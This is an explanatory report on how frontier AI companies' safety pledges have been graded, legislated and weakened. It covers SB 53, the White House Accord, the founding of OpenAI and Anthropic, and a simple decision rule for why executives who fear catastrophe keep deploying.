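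Nine companies are too few to establish a pattern, and the index's scoring method partly produces the pattern. One indicator is whether a company's leaders talk publicly about catastrophic risk, so a chief executive can raise the company's grade by giving warnings, without changing any product. Other indicators are whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire and whether it endorsed the call to prohibit superintelligence that the institute organized.

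The institute isn't neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that it has long pushed for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral complained to Axios that the grading method penalizes companies that let customers download and modify their models. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely would have little reason to treat an F for existential safety as a sign that a company is badly run.

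The finding about weakened pledges depends much less on the institute's views, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a policy. As with the White House scores, the index's staff couldn't verify what companies told them and couldn't always distinguish poor safety from poor disclosure. Both assessments put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ahead of Meta, but this agreement is less reassuring because both rely largely on the companies' own documents.

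### When a promise becomes a rule

California's SB 53 gives some of these promises legal force. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. Developers must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Gallagher, who points out that OpenAI was worth $730 billion.

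SB 53 leaves each company to decide what to promise in its framework. Shortly before the law took effect in January 2026, Anthropic published a separate document to comply with it. This document had legal force, unlike Anthropic's voluntary policy. Gallagher describes it as much less detailed than the policy, with levels of risk but no safeguards that the company must apply when a model reaches them.

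That is a predictable response to a law that punishes companies for breaking promises but not for making weak ones. A reasonable defense is that a company can set more ambitious goals if it doesn't risk a fine whenever it misses one. Gallagher also cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who argues that leaving the details open is a strength because the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to know the best standards.

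All five American companies in the index had published a policy before SB 53 took effect, so the law can't have prompted them to write their first one. Its main effect may be to stop them from withdrawing their policies altogether. The law also requires companies to follow their policies, so a state official, and not just a watchdog group, can object if a company ignores its own rule, as xAI did in 2025.

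Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice, but those that do can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The code is stricter than SB 53 about thresholds, which must be measurable. Signatories must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

Signing the code doesn't reliably predict whether a company has published a safety framework. Mistral signed both the code and the Seoul commitments but still had no public framework in June 2026. Meta refused to sign the code, but it has published a framework and told the institute that it had substantially put that framework into practice. Meta is still bound by the AI Act, so its refusal is weak evidence of how it will behave.

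### The White House Accord

With their newest promise, companies return to voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an AI safety accord that calls for internal controls, monitoring by the company's own staff, independent audits and board oversight, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is "morally binding," which means that no law enforces it.

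The Accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies agreed on a schedule with the government's AI task force. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, but faces no penalty for missing the deadline. A Chinese financial news report, *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (CFi.CN, 2026), says a plan for technical controls in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity is due at the same time. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that the companies set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

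| Step | Date | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six companies sign the Accord | September 29, 2026 | Done |
| Task force adopts its charter | October 2026 | Done |
| Companies and task force agree on deadlines | December 3, 2026 | Done |
| Each company forms an internal safety team | December 31, 2026 | Due |
| Each company hires an outside auditor | December 31, 2026 | Due |
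| Companies publish a plan for technical controls | December 31, 2026 | Due |
| Minimum internal controls are in place | End of January 2027 | Due |
| Board reviews | January 2027 | Due |

So far, the companies and the government have completed only paperwork. The Accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, because outsiders will be able to check by a fixed date whether a company has hired an auditor. They had no comparable way to check a general promise to empower safety teams. Wang and colleagues found that only two of the 16 companies had shown they kept that promise.

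A company could meet the December deadline without changing much. Anthropic and OpenAI already have safety teams and have given outside evaluators access, so they may need to do little more than sign a contract. SpaceX, which has owned xAI since early 2026, would have to do more. In July the Future of Life Institute reported no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, so a working team there by the new year would be a real change that followed a promise. Whether it affected deployment would depend on what the team and the auditor could do about problems they found, especially whether either could delay a release that Musk wanted.

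## What did company founders who accepted the warnings go on to do?

Musk was warning about AI years before he owned an AI company, and so was Altman. The founders of DeepMind and Anthropic also took the danger seriously before they had anything to sell. Few executives have considered the arguments for longer, and all of these founders went on to build more powerful AI. They gave many of their reasons in emails, essays and sworn testimony.

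### From DeepMind to OpenAI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. A year later, Legg spoke candidly about the risks of AI in an interview with Less Wrong, according to NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is now famous for opposing the technology and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, helped DeepMind get its first funding. He introduced Hassabis and Legg to the investor Peter Thiel, according to *Book Review*, an online review of a biography of Hassabis.

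Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, interviewed him for more than 30 hours and believes he sincerely cares about safety. But Mallaby said at a Council on Foreign Relations book launch that Hassabis became obsessed with AI in his teens, when it could do almost nothing. Hassabis then turned down more than $1 million in today's money to study computer science. He would probably have built AI even if nobody had warned him about it.

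Hassabis's own warning seems to have had more effect on Musk. In Mallaby's account, Musk said that a colony on Mars would keep humanity safe if anything went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that an AI could build its own rocket and follow. After a long silence, Musk said he wanted to do AI too. He tried to buy DeepMind, but Google bought it in 2014.

Altman's path is easier to follow because he wrote so much down. In early 2015, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, he published *Machine intelligence, part 1*, in which he called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." He argued that such a system could wipe people out without hating them, while pursuing some other goal, because the resources people need could be useful for most goals.

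In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman proposed regulation as the remedy. Governments would watch for groups getting close to superhuman AI. Beyond a certain point, developers might have to work on computers cut off from outside networks and have a person approve each round of the AI's self-improvement. He thanked several people for reading drafts, especially Dario Amodei.

The two posts did not suggest that worried people should build the technology themselves, but by May 25, 2015, Altman was proposing this in an email to Musk. The email came out through Musk's later lawsuit and appears in a reader's compilation, *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Altman had wondered whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and concluded "almost definitely not." If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, someone other than Google should do it first. He suggested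 a "Manhattan Project for AI" under a nonprofit.

Altman was also planning a public letter about regulation. In June he told Musk that they should release it only after the new lab was under way, so building AI came ahead of asking governments to control it. In November he proposed a bylaw requiring the lab's board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. OpenAI launched on December 11, 2015.

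### What the trial added

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and sued in 2024, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying the company's nonprofit mission. At the trial, which began in April 2026, Musk told the jury AI "could kill us all" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*).

Musk said OpenAI grew out of an argument with Google co-founder Larry Page. According to Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026), Musk asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Page said that would be fine as long as the AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for caring more about people. This is Musk's account of a private conversation.

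Altman put more weight on who would control the technology. Fortune (2026) reports that he testified that the founders didn't think any one person should control artificial general intelligence, whatever their intentions, and that Musk's attempts to gain more control had worried him. He also said that becoming a for-profit company was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

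The testimony and the emails both indicate that fear of Google was part of why OpenAI was founded. The testimony is otherwise weaker evidence than the emails, because both men were explaining their motives a decade later, in a case where Musk wanted more than $150 billion in damages. The verdict doesn't help either, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late and so never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission (Michigan Public, 2026).

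### The case for building what you fear

The founders' reasoning can be set out in five steps:

1. Somebody will build AI that is more capable than people, whatever we do.
2. Whoever builds it first will have a lot of influence over how it turns out.
3. The company most likely to get there first shouldn't have that influence.
4. We would use it more responsibly.
5. Our joining in will do more good than harm.

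The first step is hard to test, and it becomes more plausible every time someone acts on it. Altman gave no argument for it in his May email.

The third and fourth steps depend on trust, which didn't last long among the founders. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and described its philosophy as "one mind to rule the world," though DeepMind's founders also feared catastrophe. By September 2017, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had a similar worry about Musk. They emailed him that the company structure he wanted would let him become a dictator if he chose to. In the same email, they told Altman they didn't understand why he cared so much about being chief executive and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

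Anyone who distrusts the current leader can reuse this argument. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, Musk founded xAI in 2023, and Sutskever started his own lab in 2024. Their grievances differed, and not all were about safety, but founders have used reasoning that seems to justify one careful lab to start several competing ones.

That makes the fifth step the weakest. OpenAI began competing immediately. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's staff, and he asked Musk for permission to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In July 2017, Sutskever wrote that to be in the business of building safe AGI, OpenAI needed the best AI results each year. He also wanted to go from 600 specialized chips to 5,000 as soon as possible.

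Brockman saw the danger, writing to Musk in January 2018 that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI wasn't willing to destroy the world in a close race. In the same email he proposed building a massive data center and growing from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020. He also thought OpenAI was on course to solve safety, at least in outline, within three years. If he believed that, expanding so quickly would have seemed much less reckless to him.

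The clearest sign that OpenAI sped up its rivals is Google's response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is war." Google merged its two AI labs, and Mallaby says it overtook OpenAI within two and a half years. Altman had wanted someone other than Google to develop advanced AI first, but OpenAI's success made Google move faster. Another start-up might eventually have provoked the same reaction, but probably not as soon.

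### An argument that changed a release policy

At first OpenAI's founders planned to publish most of their research. *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, criticized this plan on safety grounds in December 2015, days after OpenAI launched. Someone sent the essay to Musk and warned that openness might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman on January 2, 2016.

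Sutskever replied within an hour. He accepted that if AI could improve very suddenly, and if safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would help someone unscrupulous build a dangerous system. He wrote that OpenAI should therefore become less open as it got closer to its goal, though sharing was still the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk answered, "Yup."

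OpenAI's founders considered an argument about catastrophe and agreed that it should affect what they released. But Sutskever may already have held this view, and agreeing in 2016 didn't require the founders to give anything up. By the time OpenAI became more secretive, it also had commercial reasons to keep its methods from competitors.

### Anthropic and the "race to the top"

Amodei entered the field in 2014 because he hoped AI would speed up medical research. He soon came to think that it would also bring serious risks and wondered whether to work on it at all. As he describes in his November 2026 essay, he concluded that the danger depends on how carefully people build AI, so a careful company could make the total risk lower than if it didn't exist.

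Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy for influencing other companies a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes its safety techniques so that other companies can adopt them, and it uses responsible practices to attract talented people, which is meant to pressure competitors to match it. When recruits accept an offer because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done this.

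Amodei admits "a real tension" in this strategy, because a company has more influence over its rivals when it leads, but leading also speeds up the whole field. He adds that the strategy still works to some extent when a company is behind, which leaves open how much of a lead Anthropic needs.

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic encourages both a race toward better safety practices and a race toward superintelligence. That is a bad tradeoff if, as Mowshowitz thinks, even the best company's practices are far from adequate. Amodei has to believe that careful work can make the risks very small. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

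Other companies followed Anthropic in publishing safety policies, which gives Amodei some support, though the Seoul pledge and new laws also pushed them to do so. But companies can also copy each other's retreats, and Anthropic was one of the four that weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. The central claim, that Anthropic's existence lowers the total risk, remains a matter of judgment because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Since September 2026, Amodei has thought that the industry needs to slow down.

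### Two public statements in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it. He had incorporated an AI company that same month, and he announced it as xAI in July.

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it. By the end of the year, all three men's companies had released a major new model.

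| Leader | What he signed | Company's next major model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elon Musk | Pause letter, March 2023 | Grok (xAI), November 2023 |
| Sam Altman | Extinction statement, May 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI), November 2023 |
| Demis Hassabis | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Gemini (Google), December 2023 |
| Dario Amodei | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Claude 2 (Anthropic), July 2023 |

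None of these releases broke a promise. The extinction statement didn't mention pausing, testing or releasing anything. The pause letter asked labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but signing it didn't commit anyone to stop their own work, and the letter set no penalty for labs that carried on. Musk arguably stayed within its terms anyway, because the first Grok was less capable than GPT-4 and came out after the six months were over.

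Still, starting a new AI company is hard to reconcile with asking the industry to stop. The judge in Musk's lawsuit made a similar point when his lawyers wanted an expert to testify about extinction. Reuters reports that she found it "ironic that your client, despite these risks, is creating a company" in the same field. When someone at the trial asked why xAI wasn't a charity, Musk said that for-profit companies can benefit society too.

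The extinction statement is easier to reconcile with what its signers did. A chief executive can consistently believe that governments should treat the danger as a priority and that one company stopping alone would achieve little. Hassabis encouraged government action in 2023 by suggesting that Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, host an international conference on AI safety, according to Mallaby. The conference took place that year and brought governments together, but it required very little of Google.

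### Did the warnings cause the race or excuse it?

The warnings may have changed the founders' behavior enormously, by leading them to start companies that would not otherwise have existed. Or the founders may have wanted to build powerful AI anyway, and the warnings gave them a respectable reason to do it.

OpenAI's early history supports the first reading. Within months of describing the threat, Altman proposed a lab, and he gave his reasons in a private email, so they can't have been marketing. The founders also gave up some money by choosing a nonprofit, and Altman wanted researchers' financial rewards to be unrelated to what they built. In February 2016 Brockman was offering recruits a salary and bonus of about $300,000 a year, and one who was close to accepting earned $800,000 at Facebook.

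But the same emails also show plenty of ambition. In 2017 Musk insisted on initial control of the proposed for-profit company. Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had let the prospect of financial returns drive their decisions, and had avoided the question of who would control AGI because they thought their shares were good enough. In June 2015, according to Galef's *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (2015), Altman joked that AI would probably destroy the world but people would build some "great companies" first.

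The founders could also have paid other people to study the danger without building anything. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each had an annual budget of only about $1 million, and Musk had given $10 million for safety research. That was a large gift for such a small field, but he went on to give OpenAI at least $38 million. In 2015 he wanted OpenAI to announce $1 billion in funding so that it wouldn't look hopeless beside Google and Facebook.

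The first reading fits OpenAI best. Without the warnings, Altman and Musk might well have invested in AI, but they probably wouldn't have started a nonprofit lab to compete with Google in 2015. The second fits DeepMind better, since Hassabis wanted to build AI long before he had a company. Anthropic falls in between. Its founders were already building frontier models at OpenAI, so their concerns about safety may have changed where and how they built AI more than whether they built it. The warnings probably increased the number of frontier developers. Competition and the need for money explain much of what those companies later did, whatever their founders' motives.

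Founders are also a misleading sample, because many people accepted the same arguments and didn't start a company. Yudkowsky's institute has argued for years against the race to build AI. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026. Sutskever is harder to classify. He helped fire Altman in November 2023, then regretted it and voted to bring him back. He had also helped lead an OpenAI team working on the safety of future models, which the company disbanded. He now runs a competing lab, as *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* recounts.

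Google and Anthropic kept building AI after Hinton and Coxon left. Mallaby defends Hassabis on similar grounds. Hassabis could have given up AI to become a physics professor at Princeton, but Mallaby doubts that this would have made anyone safer.

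## Why would an executive who believes the warning still deploy?

An executive can be convinced that AI might kill everyone and still think that their company would achieve almost nothing by stopping. Mallaby similarly separates the danger of AI from one person's power to reduce it when he doubts that Hassabis could have made anyone safer by leaving the field.

### A simple decision rule

Suppose a company cares only about outcomes, including both its own profits and whether a catastrophe happens. It should stop building AI on its own if

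d × L > V

Here d is how much the chance of catastrophe falls if the company stops, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and V is what the company gives up by stopping, such as revenue and its lead over competitors. L and V must be in the same units.

For example, using invented numbers, suppose a company puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, the loss from one (L) at 1,000 and the value of deploying (V) at 5. Stopping alone would lower the chance by only 0.1 percentage points, because rivals would soon fill the gap. The expected gain from stopping is 0.001 × 1,000, or 1. That is less than the 5 the company would give up, so it continues.

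Suppose the chief executive then hears a persuasive argument that doubles both the estimated chance of catastrophe and d. The chance is now 40%, and stopping alone would lower it by 0.2 percentage points. The gain from stopping is 2, so the company still continues. If d kept rising in proportion to the chance, stopping alone would be barely worthwhile even for an executive who was certain of catastrophe.

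The answer changes if all the companies slow down together, because no rival is left to deploy in their place. If that lowers the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, each company gains 50, ten times what it gives up.

| What the company considers | Chance of catastrophe if nothing changes | d (percentage points) | Gain (d × L) | Cost (V) | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
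| Stopping alone | 20% | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | Continue |
| Stopping alone, after a warning doubles both estimates | 40% | 0.2 | 2 | 5 | Continue |
| Slowing together with every other company | 20% | 5 | 50 | 5 or less | Slow down |
| Stopping alone, if it believes its presence makes AI safer | 20% | −0.1 | −1 | 5 | Continue |

Warnings mostly raise the estimated chance of catastrophe, but the decision to deploy depends on d. Soares's talk at Harvard, for example, was about why AI could cause extinction. Someone could accept all of it and learn nothing about whether one company's restraint would help.

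The last row of the table shows the founders' argument for building a technology they fear. If a company thinks its presence lowers the risk, d is negative, and the company believes that stopping would make a catastrophe more likely. A warning that doubled the figures in that row would give the company more reason to continue, because its help would seem more necessary.

These results depend on L being only 200 times V. Someone who counts every human life might put L at a million, and then lowering the chance by a thousandth of a percentage point would be worth 10, enough to justify stopping. So an executive who takes extinction seriously can defend continuing only by arguing that one company's stopping would make practically no difference, not just a small one, or that it would make things worse. Leaders of AI companies have argued both.

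### Where the rule fails

A company might stop even when d is close to zero, for reasons the rule leaves out, such as liability. It may expect to pay for harm its own model causes, even if a rival would have released a similar model a month later. In the example, a 2% chance of owing 300 in damages would add 6 to the expected cost of continuing, enough to make the company stop. Liability works best for moderate disasters, because nobody could sue after human extinction.

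Reputation can have a similar effect. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund argue that deploying a model without adequate safeguards would have broken Anthropic's former promise to pause and attracted public scrutiny, possibly from regulators too. (They work at GovAI, an AI governance research institute, but were giving their own views.) They add that an actual pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have prompted others to act. If so, d is larger than it looks, because it should include any effect on rivals and governments.

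Finally, some leaders may refuse to take part in causing harm even if it would happen without them. Anthropic (2023) took this position in a footnote to its first Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing catastrophic risks. The company wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to."

### Anthropic's promise to pause

That policy is the best available test of the rule, because Anthropic first made a promise that did not depend on what its rivals did and later explained why it was withdrawing that promise.

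The 2023 version sorted models into levels with increasingly strict safeguards, a system loosely based on US government standards for handling dangerous biological materials. A model reached the third level if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed a limited ability to act on its own. Anthropic promised to stop making its models more capable, or to delay releasing new ones, whenever it couldn't meet the requirements for their level. It expected the third level's requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two.

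Anthropic presented the promise as one that did not depend on what other companies did. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, it said it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and called the pause perhaps the policy's most notable feature. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless it had adequate safeguards.

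Exceptions in Anthropic's policy weakened it. According to Williams and Freund, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

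Anthropic removed the promise on February 24, 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reports. He also said that unilateral commitments didn't make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead." In the rule's terms, Kaplan was saying that d is about zero. Anthropic has also argued that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" and accomplish little else, according to Stephen Downes's commentary on Amodei's September essay.

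Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes further and argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, which could make the world less safe. In that case, d would be negative. The policy adds that this situation hasn't yet arisen, so Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

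Among the other reasons Anthropic (2026) gave for the change was that a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards for the higher levels. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that the strictest standard for protecting model weights, designed to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible." Keeping the promise could therefore have meant a very long pause, which would make V enormous.

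Anthropic also found it hard to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But those tests couldn't show that the risk was high, and a longer laboratory trial was inconclusive too. This matters for d because a pause is more likely to influence rivals and governments if the company can show them clear evidence of danger.

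Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including the third level's protections, which it had introduced in May 2025. Those protections include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop better filters and that it could put the protections in place at reasonable cost. This is the company's assessment of its own policy, but it fits the rule. If a filter lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 points and costs 0.5 instead of 5, the gain of 1 is enough to justify it, whatever rivals do. A company can therefore respond to a warning by adding safeguards and never find it worthwhile to stop deploying.

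### What replaced the promise

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also publishes a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances.

The goals aren't binding, but Anthropic publishes its progress on them. One goal was to develop a way to test its filters for chemical and biological weapons that would find weaknesses at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished this in October 2026, almost three months early. The work may well make its models safer, but a company can meet a goal like this without holding back a model.

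Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations:

- It has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make a strong argument that they have contained the risk. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

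The rule is most likely to favor waiting in these situations. A company with a big lead loses less by waiting, and nobody immediately takes its place. If every other developer is careful, the one careless company accounts for much of the remaining danger, so its d is large.

But the conditions are hard to meet. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly helped double the rate of AI progress. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. Being ahead isn't enough to meet the conditions. Karpf (2026) wrote in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Anthropic was winning the AI race, but that isn't clear evidence that its rivals are far behind.

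In April, Anthropic clarified in its policy that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances it thinks appropriate (Anthropic, 2026, change log). Because such a pause is optional, outsiders can hardly hold the company to it.

### Was Anthropic right to drop it?

Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after examining it closely. They think Anthropic had three options. Keeping the promise and pausing would have let competitors overtake it. Keeping the promise but relying on the exception would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They think the third option, openly dropping the promise, was the best, and they had never expected Anthropic to pause anyway.

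They also describe a problem with the old policy, which was meant to make Anthropic act on danger. Crossing a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one.

Mowshowitz is much harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published in April. He gives Anthropic credit for admitting it wouldn't keep its promises, but he thinks it broke commitments people had relied on. To him, the old exception read like a plan for emergencies, but Anthropic is now willing to reach dangerous thresholds before anyone else. He worries that a less careful rival will become an excuse for proceeding at almost any level of risk.

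Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He still thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thinks the company should face consequences for breaking its word.

Even some of Anthropic's critics agree that pausing because of the old policy would have been a mistake. They mainly object that Anthropic gave the impression it would pause regardless, and benefited from the trust this earned. The 2023 policy is now much weaker evidence that fear of catastrophe could make a company stop alone.

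Williams and Freund raise a harder objection. If the problem is that no company can act alone, then by its own logic Anthropic should push much harder for regulation, and in March they thought its efforts fell short. Anthropic's position has since moved in that direction. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company was planning policy proposals on the speed of AI development. In November, Amodei called for legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

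### A request for shared tools

If the rule describes how AI companies think, we would expect worried people inside them to ask for a way to slow down together, and not to promise to slow down alone. The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* does this. It asks the US government to back an international effort to create the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as AI research becomes automated.

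Its 1,171 signers include some of the people who decide what the leading companies build:

| Company | Prominent signers |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Jared Kaplan, chief science officer |
| OpenAI | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer |
| Google DeepMind | Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer |
| Meta | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI |
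| Thinking Machines | John Schulman, chief scientist |

Kaplan's signature is consistent with his argument in February that stopping alone wouldn't help. The letter gives a similar reason for wanting government involvement. It says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole field. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally."

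In the example, each company gains 50 if all of them slow down, but a company that secretly carried on would avoid losing 5 and still enjoy much of the safety created by the others' slowdown. If every company suspects the others of doing this, the agreement fails. Companies would therefore need tools to check that their rivals had really slowed down. The letter mentions existing work to monitor the release of frontier models, but that wouldn't be enough, because a company can use AI to speed up its research long before it releases anything.

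Signing the letter required very little. The signers asked for the option to slow down without saying when to use it, and they didn't commit their employers to anything. Even an executive who cared only about profit could support the letter, since any eventual limits would also apply to competitors. Schulman went further, commenting that AI companies should start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government gets involved. Companies would have to give something up to do that, so it would be better evidence of concern.

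### Investors, China and convenient beliefs

Investors make it more expensive to stop deploying. Karpf points out that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, had just made a profit two quarters in a row, and was describing a potential market of $30 trillion. A long pause would have put much of that at risk. But investors don't punish every delay. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped in November on the news that it was holding back its next model. Investors may have expected a short delay to cost little, or taken it as a sign that the model was unusually powerful.

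Rivalry with China affects d even if every American company agrees to slow down. Amodei wrote in November that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he gave this as one reason against pausing AI development. The argument is stronger when the American lead is smaller. A three-month slowdown wouldn't put China ahead if Chinese companies were a year behind, but it might if they were only two months behind. The evidence that this rivalry drives decisions comes mainly from executives' own statements, and the argument is attractive to anyone who wants to continue.

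Responsibility is also divided, so everyone can say someone else needs to act first. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down without regulation, according to Semafor. Anthropic complained in February that governments had moved slowly on safety and were prioritizing competitiveness and economic growth. The employees who signed the July letter addressed their request to Washington. Responsibility is also divided inside companies that only use AI. In IBM's survey, most of the executives responsible for AI didn't fully control spending on it.

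This leaves plenty of room for motivated reasoning, the tendency to believe what suits us. Nobody can measure d, so an executive with a lot to lose by stopping can easily settle on a low estimate. Anthropic's position changed in the direction that suited it. In 2023 it said that other companies' dangerous models wouldn't excuse its own. By 2026, when it had much more to lose, rivals' behavior had become its main reason for dropping the promise.

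The suspicious timing doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Williams and Freund, who work outside the company, think the collective action problem is real. Habryka accepts that the old policy was unworkable, even though he thinks Anthropic should stop scaling up its models and campaign for a pause. Anthropic also accepted some damage to its reputation by announcing the change openly, when it could have kept the promise on paper and looked for ways around it. Mowshowitz has said he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period and does itself significant harm by pausing.

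## When have AI companies held a model back, and what prompted it?

AI companies have delayed, restricted or scrapped models several times since 2019, even though a company that holds back alone usually expects rivals to release similar models. In the earliest cases, an argument about what might happen was enough to make a company hold back. In most of the 2026 cases, the company acted after a worrying test result or an incident, which makes it harder to tell how much the argument contributed.

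### Two early cases

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of plausible English, but published only the smallest of its four versions. It said people might use the largest to produce fake news, spam or messages impersonating someone else. Nobody was known to have done this with GPT-2, and no law required OpenAI to wait, so the company was acting on a prediction of misuse. It released the larger versions in stages, and when the last came out in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

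The decision fits Sutskever's view in 2016 that OpenAI should share less as its technology became more powerful. But OpenAI gave up little by withholding the model, because it had no commercial product at the time, and the announcement brought it a great deal of press attention. Withholding the model also became less effective, because by August two young computer scientists from Brown University had built and published their own version of the full-size model.

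Anthropic also held back a model in 2022. According to its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company trained the first version of Claude that spring and decided to use it for safety research rather than release it to the public, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

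Anthropic seems to have kept a finished model off the market for most of a year because of concerns about racing. The wait may have badly hurt its business, because ChatGPT attracted an enormous audience before Claude was available. In the spring of 2022, nobody at Anthropic could have known that would happen, and a company barely a year old may not have been ready to serve the public even without that concern. Outsiders know the reason for the delay only from Anthropic.

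### Safer versions and selected users

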